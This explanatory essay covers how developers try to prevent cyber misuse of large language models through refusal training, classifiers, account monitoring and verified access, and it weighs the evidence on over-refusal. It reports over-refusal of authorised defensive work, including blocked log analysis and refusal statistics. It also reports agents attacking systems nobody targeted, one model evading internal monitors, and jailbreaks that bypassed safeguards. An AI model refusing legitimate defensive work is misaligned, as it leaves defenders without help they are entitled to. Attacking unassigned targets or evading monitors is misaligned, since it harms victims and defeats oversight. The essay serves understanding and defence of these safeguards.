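# Preventing malicious cyber use of large language models and allocating responsibility for misuse

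## What malicious cyber use is, and who could prevent it

Large language models are programs that companies train on huge amounts of text and computer code. They can now read software, find mistakes in it and write working programs. Malicious cyber use, or misuse for short, means a person deliberately using such a model to break into, damage or spy on computer systems without permission, or to extort people through them. The people who protect those systems use the same models for much the same work, and most of the disagreement about prevention stems from this overlap.

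### How an intrusion proceeds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns what programs the target runs, which of its machines face the internet and who works there. The attacker then gets in, either through an exploit or through a deceptive message that gets an employee to give up a password (phishing). The first machine the attacker reaches seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker looks for further accounts, gains wider permissions and moves through the network. Finally, the attacker copies the files, wrecks them, or encrypts them and demands payment (ransomware).

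A language model can help at every stage of an attack. It can gather public information about a target, draft a deceptive message, search code for flaws, and write the program that steals or encrypts the data. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) matches 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two thirds of the accounts (560) used the model to prepare an attack, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered. Over the year, though, use shifted from breaking into networks towards what attackers do once inside. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could reconstruct in detail, so the proportions may not hold for attackers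 in general.

Many users now run a model as an agent instead of asking it questions and copying out the answers. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a command line or a browser. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next step, and it can link several stages of an intrusion with little human input. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft government guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, observes that serious harm usually requires a whole chain of tasks and that a model helps with only some of them. That is still true of attacks that need equipment or accomplices in the physical world, but agents make it less true of intrusions that take place entirely on computers.

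### Why a request seldom reveals its purpose

Suppose a hospital technician reads about a newly published flaw in a component of the appointment system. Repairing it means taking the system offline for a morning, so she first wants to know whether anyone could exploit the flaw on the hospital's servers. She asks a model to write a small test program to find out. An intruder who had found the same servers would ask for the same program, possibly in the same words.

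The technician's request is dual-use, meaning that an answer would help both defenders and attackers. Her job and the hospital's permission distinguish her from an intruder, but neither appears in the text of her request. She could add that she is authorised, but an intruder could claim the same. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the simpler example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that may come before either a repair or a break-in.

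OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* includes a case much like the technician's. A user asks for a working test of a published flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites. By default, the service flags the conversation, or the model declines and offers something safer, such as a program that checks which version of the software is running. That would help the technician somewhat, but it would not tell her whether the flaw is exploitable in her own setup, which was her question.

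A safeguard that judges by text alone can fail her by blocking or flagging a legitimate request, which is a false positive. It can also fail the hospital by letting an attacker through, either because the attacker told a plausible story or because the attacker used a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A stricter rule lets fewer attackers through but produces more false positives. Some requests are much easier to judge (few people have an innocent need for new ransomware), but much ordinary security work is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about a model with unusually strong hacking ability, warned users that the company's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

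### Misuse and autonomous misbehaviour

Autonomous misbehaviour is when an AI agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack. It differs from misuse in who chose the target, regardless of how much of the work the agent did. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored spying operation in which an agent ran commands and stole passwords, with people stepping in only a few times. This was misuse because people had picked the victims. In the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking skill, with no criminal involved.

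The two problems need different remedies. Checking a user's identity doesn't stop an agent from straying while it works for an honest customer or the developer's own researchers, and an agent's obedience doesn't protect anyone from an intruder who is giving it orders. OpenAI tests for the two problems separately. In one test, it gave agents very hard hacking exercises and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. This result is good evidence about straying. OpenAI uses attempted jailbreaks to measure whether Astra would help an intruder who asked.

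Public debate in 2026 often treats misuse and autonomous misbehaviour as one problem, partly because the Hugging Face incident and the first signs of Astra's abilities came within weeks of each other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, opens with both events, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions them in a single sentence, although Astra had no part in the incident. A better reason to link the two problems is that the same skill makes both dangerous, and a developer deciding whether to release a model has to guard against both. But they raise different questions of blame, because misuse always involves a culprit other than the developer and autonomous misbehaviour may not.

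### Who could have stopped a given attack

If the intruder succeeds, he will have used an agent to help him exploit the published flaw, move through the hospital's network and encrypt its records. Several parties will have had a chance to prevent this, and each will have seen a different part of the attack.

The developer trained the model, so it knows the most about what the model can do. It can also act before anyone else has access, by leaving some material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, or delaying release. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can see requests and ban accounts, but it may still struggle to tell which users are dangerous. Anthropic found that the least skilled attackers in its sample used about 16 different techniques and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques does little to identify dangerous users. The stage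 of the attack at which people used the model and the software they had built around it were better guides. Even a developer watching the intruder's conversation would not know whether the hospital had hired him to test its defences.

The developer of an open-weight model sees none of this. Anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run or alter the model outside the developer's control. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that once copies are widely available, the developer has very few ways to withdraw them or stop people from changing them.

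The host is whoever runs the model on servers. A cloud company that hosts models for customers knows who its account holders are and how heavily they use the service. Depending on its contracts, it may also see their requests, and it can cut a customer off. A website that only offers models for download can remove a file and enforce its terms of service, but it cannot see what happens on the downloader's machine. An attacker with enough hardware can run the model himself, in which case there is no separate host to intervene.

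The deployer builds the model into a product, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service tool, and inherits the model's weaknesses. It also knows what the product is for, which the developer may not, so it can limit which tools the model can use and notice when a customer-service assistant starts writing exploits.

Only the user knows the purpose of a request. In a case of misuse, the user is the attacker and could prevent the attack by not carrying it out.

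The maker of the appointment software may never learn that a model was involved, but it controls the code. It could have found the flaw before selling the product, perhaps with a similar model. It can also release a fix afterwards, though it often cannot make customers install it.

The hospital can see its own network and controls its passwords, backups and updates. It has the last chance to stop the attack, but often has the least money to do it. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) singled out small operators in healthcare, water, energy and local government. He argued that skilled attackers may once have thought such targets weren't worth the effort, but that automation reduces the effort needed.

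Governments stand outside this chain but can act on every part of it, by prosecuting attackers or by imposing duties on the others.

Each party therefore knew only part of what was happening. The user knew the intention, the developer knew the model's abilities, and the hospital knew who had permission to test its servers. Any of them might have prevented the attack, so each can point out that another failed to. Knowing who could have prevented an attack is not enough to decide who should have prevented it or who should pay.

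### Capability thresholds

Developers have tried to set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

There are other places to draw a line. A company could use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could use the estimated probability and size of the harm, which is what everyone actually cares about and which nobody can estimate reliably. Ability is a compromise between the two, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that it has become the usual choice. Most of the companies' thresholds are versions of two tests:

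- whether the model significantly helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks;
- whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without a human.

An attack of the second kind can still be misuse, since a person may have ordered it.

The wording of the thresholds varies widely. Amazon's covers what a moderately skilled person could do with the model's help, while Meta's describes a result, such as the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. The Forum concedes that "significant" help has no agreed definition. It also notes that the thresholds mostly concern novices and generally leave out expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most damage.

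OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if, with tools but no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also "Critical" if, given only a broad goal, it can devise novel strategies for cyberattacks on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish.

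A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The 2025 text added that OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified what adequate safeguards were. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and that it was pausing any activities with the model that did not meet its new security controls. Axios reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

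Astra's test results justified the label. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. While working on these, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

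A threshold of this kind describes the most a model can do, and OpenAI set it with catastrophes in mind. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on the imaginary hospital would do far less harm than that. OpenAI's safeguards also cover lesser harms, but a model well below the Critical threshold can still help the intruder.

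### The competing views

People who favour blocking want developers and hosts to stop malicious use in the model and the service, because they can see a harmful request before anyone acts on the answer. Critics of refusal reply that attackers will get help elsewhere while defenders go without, so models should refuse less. Supporters of verified access would give more cyber help to people who prove their identity and purpose than to the general public. Advocates of developer liability want the companies that build these models to pay when misuse causes harm. Their opponents hold the attacker responsible first, then those closer to the harm, such as the maker of the flawed software and the organisation that left it unrepaired. Supporters of government regulation doubt that competing companies will restrain themselves for long, and want binding rules enforced by a public authority.

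## The case for blocking harmful help in the model and the service

On this view, a commercial model should refuse to write ransomware, whatever reason the user gives. OpenAI and Anthropic both run their services that way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and uses automated monitors to detect suspicious activity. Both companies argue that the developer is well placed to stop the clear cases, and should do so by default before deciding who deserves an exception. Neither claims that it can always tell an attacker from a defender.

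The main reason to block harmful help in the model and the service is timing. When an intruder asks for a program that will encrypt a hospital's records, whoever runs the model can stop it from being written. The hospital first encounters the program when it is already running on the network, and the police usually hear of it even later.

A block also covers every user at once. A software maker that fixes a flaw has to wait for its customers to install the fix, but a developer that improves a safeguard on its own servers improves it for everyone the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June 2026, when researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released to the public. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier,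 which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension, the new classifier applied to every user.

Blocking harmful help also hinders defenders little in the clearest cases. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 lists uses that the company tries to block every time, including ransomware, spyware and the sabotage of power or water systems. It groups them because attackers gain far more from such help than defenders do. Some entries also have legitimate uses. Professional testers practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with that too because the potential harm is high and real attackers do it so often.

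Blocking harmful help does not require a perfect safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect people to keep finding jailbreaks, and both aim to make useful ones slow and expensive to find by combining several imperfect measures, each of which should catch some of what the others miss.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, which takes place before release, the developer decides what the model may help with, collects examples of permitted and prohibited help, and trains the model on them. OpenAI trains its recent models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring has to penalise unnecessary refusals as well as harmful help, because otherwise a model could get the highest score by refusing everything.

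OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, describes the examples in more detail than the scoring. Since the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI has concentrated on simulated settings in which the model works as an agent with tools, and it builds the newest of these from records of real cyber-related use. An agent could decline in words and still run a harmful command, so the training covers what the model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI also trains its models to resist jailbreaks. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, searches for inputs that defeat a model's training, and OpenAI then trains on the successful attacks.

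To test the result, OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreaks against the model alone, with the service's other safeguards switched off. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data, to check that the model had not simply memorised particular attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI had told the attackers to beat earlier GPT models. On cyber requests from ordinary conversations, which OpenAI scored from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe), Astra did slightly worse than Sol, at 0.970 against 0.983. It did better on the agent tasks built from real use, at 0.997 against 0.985. Astra therefore became much better at resisting deliberate manipulation, but its handling of plain requests changed little.

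The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be slightly better than even. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones, but a persistent attacker also learns from each failure. OpenAI's second test accounts for this by using an automated attacker that adjusts its approach over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

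Refusal training has a built-in weakness because the safeguard is part of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. A separate check can catch cases where the manipulation works.

### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier scores the conversation from outside the main model and leaves that model unchanged. Because it can check the answer as well as the question, it can stop harmful output even after a jailbreak has bypassed the model's training.

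OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology, the two fields in which OpenAI applies these checks. If it does, a slower model trained on OpenAI's safety rules identifies which category of threat the response belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. For riskier uses, OpenAI also checks the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the text it is sending to the user while another check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

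Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar arrangement. A small detector checks the model's activations for all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, altered many of them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse.

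The value of a second layer depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. Suppose refusal training misses 8.5% of a set of attacks and a hypothetical classifier misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, fewer than 1% of the attacks get past both. If the classifier misses the same attacks as the model, all 8.5% still get through. For this reason, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers in its biology safeguards. In these documents, neither company gives a figure for how much the failures of its cyber layers overlap, so readers can't multiply the published scores to get an overall success rate.

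A classifier gives each request a score, say from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. A request for new ransomware might score 0.98, and a request to explain a firewall setting 0.05. The hospital technician's request for a program to test a published flaw might score 0.6, and so might the same request from the intruder. Both get the program if the developer blocks only scores above 0.7, and neither does if it blocks everything above 0.5. A better classifier would separate many other pairs of requests, but it can't separate two identical ones, so the developer has to choose between helping the intruder and refusing the technician.

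Anthropic says openly that it sets the threshold low enough to block requests it believes are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material that was never dangerous. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in this class, reporting that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration exploit that Fable 5 had written. This is the company's own assessment of an embarrassing episode, but the claim is specific enough that others with access to those models could check it. However, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

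Anthropic and its industry partners have also drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks. The grade depends on how much the technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could find it. The first criterion can override the others. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that date, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A developer that followed this reasoning would keep adjusting its thresholds as freely available tools improved, and would stop blocking help that gave attackers nothing new.

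### Conversations, accounts and people

Some attacks contain no single request that a classifier would block. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that a user can combine individually permissible steps across conversations, accounts and tools. It therefore assesses the cyber risk of whole operations or campaigns. Its monitors scan the messages in a conversation together, and they cover a longer period of activity for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

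Account monitoring can pick up what a check on one conversation misses. Someone who fails at a jailbreak thirty times and succeeds once may look innocent in the successful conversation, and much less so in the account's history. OpenAI watches for repeated attempts to chain exploits together and for vulnerability research on a large scale. An account that passes a set level of risk goes to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a person. OpenAI can then:

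- monitor the account more closely;
- switch it to stricter blocking;
- invite the user to apply for verified access;
- remove its access to the strongest cyber capabilities;
- suspend or ban it.

The milder steps are useful because the technician could trigger the same alerts as the intruder. OpenAI describes account enforcement as "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

If a deployer builds a coding assistant on OpenAI's model, thousands of people may reach the model through one account, and banning that account would cut all of them off. Deployers can choose to attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one person without affecting the rest.

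Monitoring over time also requires records, but some businesses use AI services only if the developer keeps none of their data. Anthropic's verification programme offers fewer cyber blocks only to customers who allow data retention. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since announced a product meant to combine zero retention with misuse detection, and OpenAI has a comparable one.

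A human reviewer can use evidence from outside the conversation. They might check whether a security firm named in it exists, or notice that three new accounts are continuing a banned user's project. But review is slow and often happens after the model has answered, so it does more to limit a campaign than to stop the model from answering a first request.

A banned user can open another account. Reporting misuse to the authorities goes further than a ban because the police can pursue the person responsible. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to notify US government counterparts quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports with them before publication. American prosecutors may be unable to reach an attacker abroad, but the warning could still help likely victims prepare.

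### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI needed safeguards against both misuse and autonomous misbehaviour because it had rated Astra Critical. It planned for three catastrophes in particular: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

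The requirements applied first within OpenAI, which encrypted Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the model), tightened access to them and isolated the systems on which it trained and tested the model. These steps matter for preventing misuse because a thief with a copy could run Astra without the classifiers or account checks. OpenAI also monitored all of Astra's tool use within the company and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

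For Astra's public release, OpenAI kept the layers it had built for GPT-5.6 Sol and put most of its new misuse effort into the model's own refusals. It also trained in a second, stricter refusal setting for accounts it considers higher-risk. Astra helps with many dual-use requests under the normal setting but refuses most of them under the stricter one. OpenAI can therefore restrict a suspicious user without banning them or tightening the rules for everyone.

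OpenAI's monitors block anyone outside its verified access scheme from using Astra to run large automated searches for vulnerabilities or to build exploits that chain several flaws together. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that general users could still use it at launch for defensive work such as secure code review. OpenAI measured the effect of these restrictions by giving Astra a set of security tasks under different levels of access. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real, compared with 92% under the access given to users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's scheme for vetted defenders. On authorised attack exercises, it completed 7.4% with the default safeguards.

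Those percentages are good evidence of how much the default withholds from people who ask openly. The technician's test program falls squarely in the category that Astra almost never completes. They don't show how Astra performs against somebody who is trying to get round the restrictions, for which the relevant results come from OpenAI's attempts to break its own safeguards:

- Known jailbreaks for cyber misuse, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench.
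- Searches for new techniques did find further jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI added protections in response and said that testing continued.
- One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, counting only the model under attack.

Unlike real attackers, OpenAI's testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, which made their task easier. OpenAI also hired four outside firms, and none found a jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. The company publishes only a summary of its safeguards report because the full version contains details that could help attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the public must largely trust the final judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

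The published results suggest that much of the added protection comes from refusal training, the layer with the 8.5% failure rate. OpenAI reports that the main model's resistance to jailbreaks rose sharply, while the reasoning model in its misuse monitor performed about as well as the one it used for GPT-5.5. The monitors behind the refusal training may catch many of its failures.

A separate monitor also checks Astra's work with tools for autonomous misbehaviour. It compares the agent's written reasoning and actions with the user's instructions, and can pause or end a task when the agent departs from them. OpenAI says this monitor uses a significant amount of computing power. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors in tests that pushed it to.

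On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 generation instead of the new protections. It rated both models High instead of Critical. GPT-6 Sol built working exploits for 5.5% of a set of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra, but it refused only 79.8% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with Astra's 91.5%. An intruder targeting a poorly defended hospital might therefore do better with the weaker model.

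### How Anthropic's and Google's defaults differ

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is for everyone and has extra blocks in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has the same parameters with some of those blocks relaxed, and only vetted users can work with it directly. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 divides cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Default for Fable 5 |
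|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of physical systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
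| Benign use | Repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some false positives |

Ordinary users get help with defence but no exploits, which is close to what OpenAI chose for Astra. The two companies rated their models very differently, however. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1, released the same week, in the lower of its two tiers, noting that it was getting closer to the upper one, but still chose to add the blocks. A reader who compared only the labels would expect much looser rules for Fable 5.1 than Anthropic applies.

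Fable 5.1 blocks slightly different requests from Fable 5. It lets everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which customers receive it. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Requests seldom reveal their purpose, so using the material a user supplies as a clue is clever. But the rule will also block some defenders, such as the hospital technician, who may never have been shown the source code of the appointment system she is responsible for.

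The companies also treat flagged requests differently. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, most of Anthropic's products pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's cyber capability tests, the classifiers flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5.1's results were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, so the company concluded that an attacker gains nothing by using the newer model. A defender whose request is flagged by mistake may still get a useful answer from Opus 4.8, but that model has blocks too. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that Opus and Sonnet models refuse prohibited uses for everyone, including verified professionals, and refuse high-risk dual use by default.

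OpenAI strengthened Astra's own refusals, while Anthropic relied more on the classifiers around Fable 5.1. Without those classifiers or any added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, slightly fewer than the 96.3% for Claude Opus 5. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, which the intruder could exploit by posing as a hospital contractor. In a separate test, the classifiers flagged essentially every example of prohibited and high-risk use. These figures all come from Anthropic. In another internal test, an automated attacker was allowed 400 calls to the protected model to pursue goals such as encrypting a victim's files, and Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside firms Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and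 got no complete working exploit from that model alone.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5. In October 2026, Anthropic told ordinary users on its help page that the classifiers might still interrupt malware analysis, which resembles an item on the company's own list of benign uses. It advised professionals to apply for verification, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now offers in three tiers.

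Google's best-documented cyber safeguard combines restricted access with a training focus on defence. In September 2026 the company announced Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which it called its most capable cybersecurity model, and gave it only to trusted defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google said it had prioritised fixing vulnerabilities over offensive skills such as exploitation when it developed the model, The Hacker News reported. If that worked, an attacker who stole a defender's account would have less offensive capability to misuse. But the skills overlap, because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. The announcement covers one specialised model, so it can't be compared with the refusal rates that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for products open to everyone.

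There is still little real-world evidence that strong defaults deter attackers. In September 2026, the Florida radio station WDBO reported on misuse cases that Anthropic had disclosed. Only one, a covert campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. One would expect this pattern if those models' stronger safeguards were working, but also if attackers had found older models with weaker safeguards good enough. Fable had also been widely available only since July, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

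## The case that refusals hinder defenders more than attackers

Many security researchers think default refusals hinder defenders more than attackers. Defenders ask for help openly, often in the vocabulary of the attack they are dealing with, and the model refuses. Attackers can disguise what they want or use a model that doesn't refuse.

### Defenders turned away

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted a model to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Anthropic's policy for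 Fable 5 lists log analysis as a benign use, so this looks like a false positive by Anthropic's own standard. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

The incident is weaker evidence about attackers. Hugging Face complained that no usage policy had bound the intruder, which was true, but only because OpenAI had removed the safeguards for a test. No criminal had bypassed a refusal or looked for a model that refused less. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the company's co-founder, Clement Delangue, called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions.

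Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's threat research group Talos, gives the fullest version of the defenders' complaint in *The safety penalty*. The title refers to the friction that safeguards meant for the general public add to security work. If a model won't explain an exploit, an analyst has to work it out by hand, and during a live attack the lost time helps the intruder. Bianco thinks this friction was once worth accepting because the leading commercial models were far ahead of the alternatives. He argues that open-weight models have since closed most of that gap, while the newest commercial models have tighter safeguards. He advises security teams to record how often their model refuses and to keep a fallback ready. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, but most organisations could not. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model,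 open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that some vendors are already doing what Bianco recommends, by combining several models or running open-weight ones themselves.

Refusals also interrupt more routine work. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for easy security improvements to their own product. The agent found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped it. Matt Suiche, a veteran security researcher, similarly complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that if a user asked Fable for secure code, it treated ordinary good practice as cybersecurity and handed the request to an older model.

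Blocking only the offensive half of a task still hinders defenders, because they need that half too. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent vulnerability may be unreachable or depend on a rare configuration. The hospital technician wanted her test program for the same reason.

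The security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have urged organisations to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier and respond to incidents faster. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, calls this excellent advice. Organisations that follow it will send models many of the requests that safeguards are most likely to flag.

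### How often models refuse a defender

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale AI tried to measure how often models refuse legitimate defensive work. User complaints don't show how common such refusals are. The researchers collected 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Because the organisers had authorised everything the students did, the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

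The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. Refusals were most common for system hardening, or tightening a computer's settings against attack (43.8%), and for malware analysis (34.3%). The models refused no requests for log analysis, the task that Hugging Face later could not complete with models about two years newer.

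The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But those percentages imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals involved none of them and can't be explained by a crude keyword filter. The researchers also trained a program to guess which requests the models had refused. It ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time when it had a numerical summary of each request's meaning, but only 57% of the time when it knew just whether the request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation. Guessing would have scored 50%. The models seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which is harder to fix than a list of words.

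The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, but only 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explicit justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. Such suspicion would be sensible, but it would mean that honest defenders could not improve their chances of getting help by explaining their purpose.

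The true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. In a check of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", so an answer that helped a student examine a suspicious file would have been counted as a refusal if it described the file that way. This could inflate the figure for malware analysis in particular. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe Astra or Fable.

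The larger gap in the evidence is that the sample contains no attackers. The data are consistent with a safeguard that refuses 12% of defenders' requests and 90% of attackers', but also with one that refuses 12% of both. They support the claim that refusals hinder defenders, but not that they hinder defenders more than attackers. The data also don't show how much the refusals mattered. The researchers say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result.

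Classifying every refusal as a mistake is debatable. One student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, as practice for a competition. The purpose was innocent, but a developer who saw only the text of the request could reasonably think it came from an intruder.

### Why most flags can fall on honest users

Nearly all the requests a safeguard flags may come from honest users, even if the safeguard is very accurate, because honest users far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are malicious, and its classifier catches 99 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 legitimate requests along with the 99 malicious ones.

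| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

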